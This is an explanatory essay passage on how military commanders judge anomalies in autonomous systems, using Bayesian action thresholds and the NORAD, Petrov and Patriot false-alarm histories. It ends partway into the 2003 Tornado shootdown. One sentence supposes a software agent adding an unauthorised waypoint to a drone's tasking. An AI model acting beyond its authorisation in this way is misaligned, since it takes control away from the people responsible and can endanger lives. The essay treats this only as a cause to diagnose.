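# How commanders decide whether to act when an autonomous system behaves unexpectedly

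## The decision a commander faces when a machine behaves unexpectedly

Armed forces use autonomous systems to watch borders, patrol the sea, intercept missiles and sort intelligence. An autonomous system is a machine that, once activated, carries out a task without further human input; it can be a weapon, a vehicle or a software agent. An anomaly is anything the system does that the people responsible for it did not expect, whatever the cause. When an anomaly occurs near an armed neighbour, someone in the chain of command has to decide whether to act, often before anyone can establish what went wrong. That person may act on a threat that does not exist (a false alarm) or fail to act on a real one (a miss). Collecting the evidence that would prevent a false alarm takes time, and the delay can cause a miss.

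In a hypothetical case, a frigate has launched a patrol drone over disputed water. Twenty kilometres from a foreign warship, the drone turns towards it, flying at 150 kilometres an hour, and does not turn back when its operator sends a recall order. The frigate's commander and the foreign captain each have eight minutes to act before the drone reaches the warship. The foreign captain can see the drone on her radar but does not know about the recall order.

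At least five explanations fit. The drone may have a malfunction, which is a fault in its hardware, software, data or radio link. It may be suffering interference from an opponent who has jammed the link, fed it false navigation signals or hacked it. The turn may be the result of a specification error, meaning that the drone is following its programming in a situation its makers did not foresee. For example, they may have programmed it to inspect any vessel that crosses a certain line, and given that rule priority over a recall, without considering that a foreign warship might drift across. The drone's owner may have ordered the approach through a headquarters ashore that forgot to inform the frigate. Finally, a software agent, a program that plans its own steps towards a goal and operates other programs to reach it, may have added a waypoint to the drone's tasking queue in pursuit of something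 nobody authorised.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive on how American forces develop and use such weapons, groups malfunction, interference and specification error together as "failure". Its definition includes coding errors, degraded communications, jamming, false signals, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The grouping makes sense for a tester who wants to keep a weapon from hitting the wrong thing, but a commander needs to tell the causes apart because they call for different responses. A malfunction calls for an immediate warning to the foreign ship, interference calls for a defence against whoever is causing it, and an order from headquarters may call for no recall at all.

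### Which evidence tells the explanations apart

| Explanation | What people can learn within minutes | What would settle it | Time needed to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Fault codes in the drone's status data; a dead link | Examination of the recovered aircraft | Days to weeks |
| Interference | Noise on the control frequency; a satellite position that disagrees with radar; other craft nearby in the same trouble | A fix on the jamming transmitter, or a study of the logs after a hack | Minutes to hours for jamming; weeks or more for a hack |
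| Specification error | Healthy status data and a course that matches a rule in the mission file | A rerun of the same inputs in a simulator | Hours to days |
| Order by the owner | Answers from each headquarters that can task the drone | The order log and the person who signed the order | Minutes for the owner; possibly never for the foreign captain |
| Software agent | A valid order in the log that no person recognises | The agent's own record of its steps | Days to weeks |

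The durations are rough estimates for the invented case. Almost all the conclusive evidence arrives after the eight minutes are over, and the early signs fit more than one explanation. A dead link looks the same whether the radio broke or someone jammed it. An order that no person recognises could come from a software agent or from an intruder with a stolen password. A few phone calls can rule out an explanation, but they will rarely narrow the possibilities to one.

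Complexity makes the diagnosis slower still. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, point out that an error in one component can cause errors in others, and that the dependencies between components are often indirect and nonlinear, so the component that visibly fails may not be the cause. Machine learning adds another obstacle when it makes a system opaque, meaning that nobody can trace its path from input to output. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, note that users of such a system may not know which mistakes are possible, let alone why one occurred. If the system can rewrite its own program during operation, investigators may never be certain which code was running.

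The foreign captain has even less information, because she cannot read the drone's status data or the frigate's order log. The frigate's crew can radio her that the drone has malfunctioned. That message is useful, but a state that had sent the drone on purpose could send the same one.

### Who decides

Typically the operator controls the drone, the ship's commander is responsible for the ship and its aircraft, and a headquarters ashore makes the decisions that could widen a confrontation, except for the most serious, which go to ministers. Rules of engagement are orders, set in advance, on when, against whom and with how much force a unit may act. Under these rules, the commander on the spot usually decides whether to use force in self-defence, and higher levels decide on most other uses of force.

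Many Western armies also teach mission command, under which a superior sets the objective and leaves the method to the subordinate closest to events. In practice, the decision can instead go to someone farther away. Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021), in *From Tools to Teammates*, interviewed 17 serving Australian Army officers, several of whom doubted that the doctrine survives digital communications. One officer said, "We have invested decision-making authority to people with the least situational awareness". A live video feed lets a general hundreds of kilometres away watch the drone turn, but asking him what to do uses up some of the eight minutes.

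Military writers describe the human role by its place in a loop. A person is "in the loop" if the machine cannot take its next step without approval, "on the loop" if it proceeds while the person watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if no one can step in. Wood and Rebera warn that being in or on the loop does not ensure control, because the person may misunderstand the system, react too slowly, or defer to it. The frigate's operator was on the loop until the recall order failed and out of it afterward, regardless of how the drone was officially classified.

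US doctrine looks set to have more people monitor AI systems ("on the loop") rather than approve their actions ("in the loop"). NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting principles the Pentagon revised in April 2026 envision "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The article is based on Bloomberg's reading of the unpublished document. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

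### Trust in machines and trust in people

The commander and the captain both have to judge how far to believe a machine, but the word "trust" hides a difference between their positions. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022) summarises traditional definitions of trust as requiring a reasonable belief in the other party's competence and goodwill. A machine has no goodwill to assess, so Balis and O'Neill settle for expectations about its performance. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) similarly defines trust in a machine as confidence that its conclusions are reliable and that it can do its task. The Australian interviews by Neads and colleagues fit this division. They found that trust among soldiers depends as much on integrity as on competence, whereas trust in a machine depends on whether it is reliable, predictable and useful. People also tend to forgive a machine's failure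 less readily than a person's.

While the frigate's commander is asking about reliability, the foreign captain is asking about the motives of the state that owns the drone. The more reliable she believes the drone to be, the less likely a malfunction seems and the more its approach looks deliberate. A state known for excellent engineering will therefore find it harder to persuade a neighbour that its drone has gone astray. Better data may improve her inference but will not remove the difficulty altogether, since an adversary's actual intentions, as Balis and O'Neill put it, cannot be ascertained reliably.

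Neither officer judges the equipment from scratch. Institutional trust is an organisation's settled reliance on a system, and it shows in tests, doctrine, training and default settings more than in anyone's opinion. A navy that leaves its air defences on automatic by default has already made much of the captain's decision. Organisations have to maintain this trust. A retired colonel told Balis and O'Neill that French parachute regiments lost confidence when the army introduced machines to pack parachutes, and that the army helped restore it by making the machine's supervisor jump with a randomly chosen parachute that the machine had packed. Neads and colleagues report that staff in a British exercise lost trust in a digital map after limited bandwidth caused it to show some friendly units in out-of-date positions. The staff began to check every location by radio and eventually went back to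 paper.

Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable a system is in the current conditions, which may differ from those in which it was tested. According to Konaev and colleagues, investigators of the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a woman in Arizona found that the software recognised pedestrians accurately in simulations but performed poorly when people crossed unexpectedly or walked beside a bicycle. Trust based on the simulations was therefore too high for real streets. Too little trust is also a problem, because people then leave capable machines unused and lose time.

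Automation bias, which researchers have measured in experiments, is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should raise doubt. Neads and colleagues note that when people take advice from a system they trust, their own failures tend to mirror the system's error rate. Some of the Australian officers suggested that people may also defer to the computer deliberately, because someone who overrides it may later have to explain in court why his judgement was better. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes an imaginary case in which an air traffic controller who cannot understand a program's recommendation in time may follow it anyway, or ignore the program from then on.

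### What one alarm is worth

Suppose the captain's radar software now classifies the drone's approach as an attack. The software detects 95% of attacks, and it raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless approaches. Suppose too that one approach of this kind in 1,000 is an attack. That figure, the probability before any alarm, is the prior. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

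P(attack, given an alarm) = (0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.087

So even when the sensor works as specified, the chance that an alarm means an attack is about 8.7%. Out of 100,000 approaches, 100 are attacks, and 95 of those set off the alarm. The other 99,900 are harmless, but 1% of them, 999, set it off too. Of the 1,094 alarms, 95 are real. The captain needs the share of alarms that come from attacks, which is easy to confuse with the share of attacks that cause an alarm, 95%. Automation bias here would mean treating an 8.7% chance as a near certainty because the sensor raised an alarm.

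Suppose an infrared camera with the same error rates also reports an attack. An alarm is 95 times as likely in an attack as in a harmless approach, so each alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 95. The odds start at 1:999, rise to 95:999 after the first alarm, and reach 9,025:999 after the second, which is a probability of about 90%.

That jump depends on the radar and camera erring fully independently. Whether the approach is an attack or harmless, a radar error must not make a camera error more likely. If the second warning comes from a display that uses the same radar data, and so alarms whenever the radar does, it adds no information and the chance of attack stays at 8.7%. Partial overlap weakens the second warning more than one might expect. If the camera repeats just one in ten of the radar's false alarms, two alarms mean about a 47% chance of attack; if it repeats half of them,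 the chance is about 15%. An officer who hears a second warning should therefore ask first where its data came from.

### The action threshold

Whether 8.7% is enough depends on what each error would cost. Call the cost of a false alarm F, the cost of a miss M, and the probability of a real attack p. Acting costs (1 − p) × F on average and holding back costs p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when

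p > F / (F + M)

and the fraction on the right is the action threshold. Take shooting down the drone. If the captain judges a hit on her crewed ship to be 20 times worse than the wrongful destruction of an uncrewed aircraft, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%, and one alarm suffices. Firing on the frigate that launched it is another matter. If a false alarm there, which could start a war, is 20 times worse than a miss, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95.2%, and even two independent alarms fall short. The captain and her evidence are the same in both cases, so it makes little sense to ask whether the evidence is "good enough" without naming the action.

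Institutions set such thresholds in words. The Department of Defense directive calls for keeping unintended engagements to an acceptable level while forces still meet their objectives, and it adds that this does not mean never engaging targets. In effect, the directive counts failing to engage a valid target as a harm too.

### The value of waiting

One alarm justifies shooting down the drone if the captain has to choose immediately, but often she can wait. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 20, then after one alarm the average loss is 0.91 for shooting and 1.74 for holding fire. If she can wait for the independent camera and then follow its result, the average loss drops to about 0.10, because the camera will most probably stay silent, and silence lowers the chance of an attack to about 0.5%. The reduction of roughly 0.8 compared with shooting immediately is the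 value of the information.

Against it stand the options lost. Let d be the chance that a real attack succeeds before the camera delivers. The average cost of waiting is then

0.087 × [20d + 1 × (1 − d)] + 0.009

where the 1 inside the brackets is the 5% of attacks that the camera would miss, at a cost of 20 each, and the 0.009 is the chance that both sensors are wrong about a harmless drone. Waiting remains better than shooting until d reaches about one half. This is a surprisingly tolerant result. Even where a single alarm clears the threshold, the captain should wait for an independent check unless the delay is about as likely as not to cost her the ability to respond.

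With eight minutes left and a camera check that takes one minute, d is small. For a missile seconds from impact, d is close to 1, and waiting means accepting the hit. Balis and O'Neill similarly argue that in automated missile defence, the risk of responding late may in most cases exceed the risk of occasional accidents. Waiting is also pointless if no result could change the decision. A second alarm from the camera would not justify firing on the frigate, because it would leave the probability at 90%. Firing would require a third independent source, which would raise the probability to 99.9%.

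### Limits of the model

Nobody knows the prior, which is the probability that any given approach is an attack. If one approach in 100 is an attack, a single alarm means a 49% chance of attack. If one in 10,000 is, the chance is 0.9%, and the captain should not shoot even at the low threshold. Records help little because militaries meet their adversaries only sporadically and, as Balis and O'Neill observe, too few past events resemble the present one to cover the variables that matter. The prior also changes in a crisis, when the captain needs it, so a figure from a quiet year may mislead.

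The harms are also hard to quantify, because no agreed unit covers dead sailors, a lost ship and a war that might or might not follow. However, the model needs only the ratio between them. At a probability of 8.7%, shooting is right if a miss is more than about 10.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and an officer may be able to judge that without putting a number on either. Near the threshold, though, tiny changes in the evidence reverse the advice. Larwood and colleagues describe the same instability in a signal that switches between green and red at 50%. Engineers can damp such a signal so that small fluctuations don't switch it, but an officer can fire only once. The model also includes only two actions, while a captain can hail the frigate, turn away or fire a warning shot, and many such moves gain time or information with little downside.

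Opponents are the most serious difficulty, because the calculation treats attacks as random. An adversary who learns the threshold can stay just below it. He can send harmless drones week after week until the crew treats every alarm as false, and then send an armed one. He can feed false data to the radar and the camera together, so that they no longer provide independent evidence, with no visible sign of the change. Or he can provoke the shot, if the wreck of an unarmed aircraft is worth more to him than the aircraft. Keeping the threshold secret makes these tactics harder, but then a neighbour with a faulty drone cannot know how close the drone can safely drift.

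## False warnings of nuclear attack, 1979 to 1983

During the Cold War, American and Soviet officers faced the frigate captain's problem with far more at stake. A missile took about 30 minutes to fly from one country to the other, and much less if a submarine launched it near the coast. Both countries built networks of satellites, radars and computers to report launches, and posted officers to judge whether the reports were true. Between 1979 and 1983, these networks falsely reported attacks several times. The American false alarms are better documented because Congress investigated them and the government has since declassified many of the officials' memoranda from the time.

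### How NORAD assessed a warning

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command, had to decide whether an attack was under way. Infrared satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor shortly after launch, and ground radars detected the missile itself some minutes later. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators to the Armed Services Committee, calls this double check a fundamental feature of the design. Other heat sources in the atmosphere and on the ground can resemble a rocket motor, but they rarely also produce a radar track.

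NORAD's computers analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts. One belonged to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the other two were the Pentagon's command centre and its reserve site in Maryland. The satellites, and the coastal radars used to detect submarine-launched missiles, also sent data directly to all four posts. An officer at SAC could therefore compare NORAD's results with the data coming directly from the sensors.

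When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the posts conferred by telephone, at one of three levels. A missile display conference brought together the duty officers and ended when NORAD's commander judged whether a threat existed. If he thought one possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could order early steps to help forces survive. A missile attack conference added the president. Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences over eighteen months:

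| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Duty officers held almost seven routine conferences a day and considered a possible threat about every four days. The routine conferences arose from physical events that sensors had detected or from changes to the sensors' position or settings.

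*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. The correct count is probably four, because *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum from that afternoon, records that officers kept the alarm below that level.

One of the four conferences concerned real missiles. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched several from the Kuril Islands as training, and the possible paths of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a White House note published by the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, the conference ended five minutes later, when the officers knew that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

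Another false alarm, on 3 October 1979, shows that a warning can be wrong even when operators report high confidence in the system. One of three radars on the West Coast reported a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. At four in the morning, the Pentagon added Colonel William Odom to the call about the warning. Odom was military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) describes listening to NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" and wondering how to use the four or five minutes left. The Pentagon duty officer considered a higher-level call that would have included Brzezinski and the defense secretary, but held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

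The radar had picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit. This was a specification error in the previous section's terms, because the equipment tracked a real object but its software reported it as a missile. Odom mentions a similar case a few weeks earlier, in which another radar accurately tracked a piece of space debris and reported the track with high confidence. That confidence evidently concerned only the tracking, and the people on the line still had to determine whether the object was a missile.

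### 9 November 1979: exercise data in the live system

On 9 November 1979, test data simulating a mass Soviet attack entered NORAD's live warning system. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. The computers passed the warning automatically to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false, so they began the procedures for a mass raid, and the duty director at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference.

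*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded the account that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for Carter. In less than a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed details inconsistent with a real attack, and NORAD staff began to notice them at about the same time. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles in flight, but the radars that should have been tracking them were also working normally and had detected none. The conference concluded in less than six minutes that there was no attack, before anyone had told Carter or Brown.

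The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) records that ten fighters had already taken off, as had the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war. The president was not aboard. Accounts differ on whether the alert level of the nuclear forces was raised. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, states that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, also describes a full alert. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. He was writing in secret within two weeks of the event, which makes his account more credible, but he was also defending his own department.

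According to the National Security Archive, engineers were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the regular display. Newspapers gave a simpler explanation, that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not received the money. The Air Force afterwards set up a separate test centre, which cost $16 million, according to GAO.

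Brown assured Carter that new rules on connecting test computers had made a recurrence impossible. Less than four months later, on 5 and 6 March 1980, test data twice entered the system as real data. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) attributes the first event to a radar's software, which treated a simulated target as real, and the second to a switch that an operator in Australia had set wrongly. No forces moved either time. The organisers of the second test had briefed every participant three days ahead and kept a voice line open between them, so everyone concerned knew of the mistake at once.

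### June 1980: a failed chip

The next alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980. The times below come from Brown's memorandum to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), and some of the detail comes from Hart and Goldwater.

| Minutes after the first false display | On the screens | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | SAC: 2 submarine missiles, soon 200 | SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch |
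| Under 2 | SAC: the display cleared after a brief period | SAC sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines, then had them shut down and stay aboard |
| 6 | SAC: 2,020 missiles, apparently from the early-warning radars | The posts looked for the source of the data |
| 12 | Pentagon: 200 missiles | The duty officer opened a missile display conference |
| Shortly after | Pentagon: 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had already landed | He raised it to a threat assessment conference; NORAD reported no attack |
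| 32 to 33 | | The conference ended, then SAC's alert |

According to Hart and Goldwater, the crews had three reasons to disbelieve the displays: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no sequence that an attack would produce, and the command posts were receiving different information. Only the sensor check would have worked equally well in November, when the false data came from a scenario written to resemble an attack. An officer who relied on whether the display looked plausible would have recognized the chip's false data but might have believed the exercise data.

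The fault was in a device that NORAD used to send messages to the other posts. To check that the lines were open, NORAD continuously sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip failed and began replacing some zeros with twos at random, so that 000 could become 002 or 200. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed nothing unusual, and NORAD had no display of the messages it was sending.

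NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and on the afternoon of 6 June the error recurred. SAC's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, and the crews went back to their aircraft. An automatic check that engineers had installed after 3 June failed to stop the false data. This time NORAD reported almost immediately that it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes.

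Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles and then 2,200. By his account, Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date is probably right, because the hour fits and the numbers resemble the 200 and 2,020 on SAC's screens. If Gates's account is accurate, the alarm came closer to reaching the president than the official list of conferences suggests.

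### Why the bombers started their engines

SAC ordered crews to their aircraft within two minutes even though it knew the data might be wrong. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) explains the policy. In the 1950s and 1960s, SAC had kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times. Once it relied on bombers on the ground, it had to ready them on any warning, however unlikely. Starting an engine does little harm and can be undone, but a bomber still parked when a missile lands is destroyed. The threshold for starting engines was therefore very low, and crossing it did not imply that anyone was close to ordering an attack.

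Still, alert steps could continue after officers had decided there was no threat. Hart and Goldwater report that the Pentagon duty officer called the threat assessment conference on 3 June to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But under standing procedures, the conference also readied the Pacific Command's airborne command post for take-off. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, and stayed up for several hours. According to a fact sheet circulated by Brzezinski (1980), the president's airborne command post had also taxied into position before the watch officer told it to hold.

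Precautions can also alarm the other side. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that such an error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In June, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might read an American alert as preparation for a strike and respond with an alert of their own. An official replied that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

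The Joint Chiefs of Staff responded by telling commands not to move forces on computer-generated warnings unless sensor data directly confirmed the threat, according to a Pacific Command history published by the National Security Archive. SAC's duty officer had previously alerted the bombers on any indication of attack, but now had to compare the computer warning with the sensor data first under most conditions. The change made false alarms less disruptive but delayed the response, and the bombers had little time to spare in an attack by submarine-launched missiles. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause a real one "to be ignored".

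### 26 September 1983: Petrov's three reasons

The details of the Soviet alarm are less certain because the public account rests largely on interviews that Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, gave years later. UPI (2019) reports that Petrov was at the Oko satellite warning centre near Moscow when he received multiple satellite warnings that American Minuteman missiles had been launched. The usual figure is five missiles, reported one after another shortly after midnight. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the warning was valid. Within minutes he reported a false alarm, then waited perhaps a quarter of an hour before the lack of any radar track showed that he was right. The public accounts mention no movement of Soviet forces. The accepted explanation is that the satellites registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket exhaust, which would make this another specification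 error.

Petrov later gave three reasons for his judgement, and they are of unequal quality.

Petrov's system showed only five missiles, and he expected an American first strike to involve hundreds, since a handful would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. The low number was good evidence against an all-out attack, but not against a small one, such as an unauthorised launch or a strike on the leadership. Soviet planners took the threat of a strike on the leadership seriously enough to build Perimeter, a system for launching a semi-automatic retaliation if the leadership was dead or out of contact. A few missiles might also have been the opening of a larger attack, aimed at the radars and command posts. In a real limited strike, Petrov's reasoning would have misled him. When a warning in October 1979 showed a single missile, American officers did not treat the low number as a reason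 to dismiss it. In November 1979, a display of 1,400 missiles was also false.

Oko had entered service only about a year earlier, and Petrov considered it unfinished. His distrust made an alarm from Oko weaker evidence of an attack, and the five warnings were not independent because they came from the same satellites. But he would have distrusted Oko just as much during a real attack. Distrusting the only sensor reporting an attack gives an officer a reason to look for another sensor, but it leaves him with whatever he believed before the alarm.

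Radar was the best kind of check on a satellite warning because radars and infrared satellites respond to different physical effects, which is also why it worked at NORAD. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that ground radars can detect intercontinental warheads only after they have risen above the curve of the Earth. American satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a Soviet missile, and the early-warning radars gave about 15. Soviet radars faced the same geometry, so they would have detected nothing for the first ten minutes or more of a real attack. If Petrov reported within a few minutes, the absence of radar confirmation was almost no evidence of a false alarm when he made his decision, and became strong evidence only afterwards.

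Together, his reasons justified doubt more clearly than they justified a firm report of a false alarm. Reporting that the warning was unconfirmed and advising his superiors to wait for the radars would have matched the evidence better, if they could be trusted to wait.

The main objection to the popular story that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war is that he had no authority to launch anything. Several layers of command stood between his report and a launch order, and any of them could have asked for radar confirmation. On the evidence available, they might well have caught the error, and nobody can show that a war would have followed if Petrov had reported the attack as real.

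Later checks on a warning help only if the people making them form their own view. A general told that the warning centre has validated an attack has less time than Petrov had, and he may mistake the validation for a second, independent warning. Political tension was also higher than in the American cases. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* argues that low tension in 1979 made American officers sceptical from the start. Petrov's alarm came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. He stopped the error at the first stage, before it reached people with less time and more reason to expect an attack.

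### Can organisations run such systems safely?

In the 1980s researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that did dangerous work with remarkably few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. Their view, which became known as high-reliability theory, is that an organisation can run a hazardous system safely if its leaders put safety first, provide backups for critical people and equipment, train constantly, let those closest to a problem act on it, and learn from small errors before they grow.

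The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that small failures will eventually combine to defeat the safeguards of any system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled, however careful its staff. The book grew out of his study of the Three Mile Island reactor accident. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that steps follow each other quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack in which to intervene. Adding back-ups may not help, because each one makes the system more complex and gives people a reason to run it closer to its limits.

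In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons and mostly agreed with Perrow. He added organisational politics to the analysis. People who run a system have careers and budgets to protect, so they tend to blame a component or an individual and to present a near miss as proof that the safeguards work.

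The NORAD alarms support the high-reliability view. Officers who dealt with odd data every day recognised the false attacks within minutes, under great pressure. Direct feeds from the sensors gave them a redundant source to check against. NORAD also learned from experience, since fighters took off in November 1979 but not in June 1980. Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly" because people corrected the machines' errors. They also recommended keeping the judgement that an attack is under way separate from the decision on how to respond, which is another form of redundancy.

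Yet the same events also illustrate Perrow's argument well. The messages that carried the false attack in June were meant to make the system safer by confirming that the lines worked. The search for the fault caused a second alert. An officer called a conference to calm things down, and an aircraft took off as a result. GAO counted 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions in the system, and nobody had foreseen these connections.

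Redundancy helped when the second source measured something different, as the radars did. But sending one computer's output to more places did harm, because a single fault could then raise alarms at SAC and the Pentagon at the same time.

Solid evidence also supports Sagan's point about learning. After the November 1979 false warning, Brown wrote that it gave him "considerable reassurance". In June 1980, he privately told Carter that the situation was "very serious" and advised being "brutally honest internally" while pursuing repairs with little publicity. Officials publicly blamed the chip, although Brown reported in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again in tests. GAO put more weight on the lack of software checks on outgoing warnings, which would have mattered whichever part had failed.

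The two sides disagree most about how close these alarms came to disaster. Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alarms had brought the United States anywhere near nuclear war. The GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both could be true, since aircraft could have taken off prematurely without the United States being close to launching missiles. Sagan's stronger claim is about what might have happened if a false alarm had coincided with a political crisis or Soviet missile tests. Such a coincidence is plausible, since the Kuril launches came less than three months before the chip failed.

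The record cannot settle this dispute. Even if each serious alarm had a one-in-ten chance of leading to a catastrophic decision, four in a row would still end harmlessly about two times in three. The thousands of routine conferences add little evidence, because they show how well officers dismiss ordinary anomalies in peacetime, and the dispute is about rare anomalies in a crisis.

Perrow's analysis suggests loosening the coupling, a remedy that does not depend on predicting the next fault. Policy partly determines how quickly a warning must lead to a decision. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, argued that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s when American war planners embraced launching missiles while under attack, before anyone could confirm explosions on the ground. Critics of that posture want to take land-based missiles off high alert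 to give commanders more time to recognize a false warning. In a real attack, however, missiles that cannot launch promptly might be destroyed.

After staff at the command posts recognised the June data as false, they seemed confused while they searched for its source. Senators Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that arrived behind a stream of erroneous data. The alarms of 1979 to 1983 do not show whether they could have, because the officers were right each time they decided that no missiles were coming.

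## Air defence errors in both directions: Patriot in 2003 and Tower 22 in 2024

The officers who handled the NORAD alarms had several minutes and a network of sensors to consult. Air defence crews may have one radar and a minute to decide, and some of them can fire on their own authority. In 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. In 2024, the night watch at Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, took no action when an attack drone appeared on the radar as an unknown object, and the drone killed three soldiers.

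### How a Patriot battery identifies what it tracks

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. The radar tracks objects in the air, and a computer sorts them into categories such as aircraft, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar's emissions). According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises an RAF inquiry, the computer recognises hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including whether they answer an electronic challenge. An aircraft that flies like a missile can therefore appear as one on the screen.

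The electronic challenge is called identification friend or foe (IFF). A ground station or an aircraft sends a signal, and a transponder on the other aircraft replies with a code. Two of the five IFF modes mattered in 2003. Mode 1 is an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used, and Mode 4 is encrypted. A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence of a friend, because an enemy would need the key to produce it. Silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy. A missile doesn't reply, but neither does a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, so IFF alone cannot identify an enemy.

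After classification, the next step depends on the operating mode. Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, describes two modes in *Patriot Wars*. The battery needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, though the operator can still abort the missile in flight. Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode is close to all-or-nothing, because the crew has few chances to influence an engagement once it has begun.

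Engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an older system the United States built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, the Army could tolerate a high risk of mistaken shots. Patriot operates lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are harder to tell apart. When the Army fielded it in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews did use it in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in that war, but no losses. The Army came out of the war with a confidence in the automatic mode that he considers unwarranted.

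### The Tornado: one minute and a wrong symbol

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, an RAF Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was a little below 18,000 feet when a Patriot battery watching for ballistic missiles detected it. The symbol on the battery's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery's IFF challenge got no reply. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did, killing both men aboard the aircraft.

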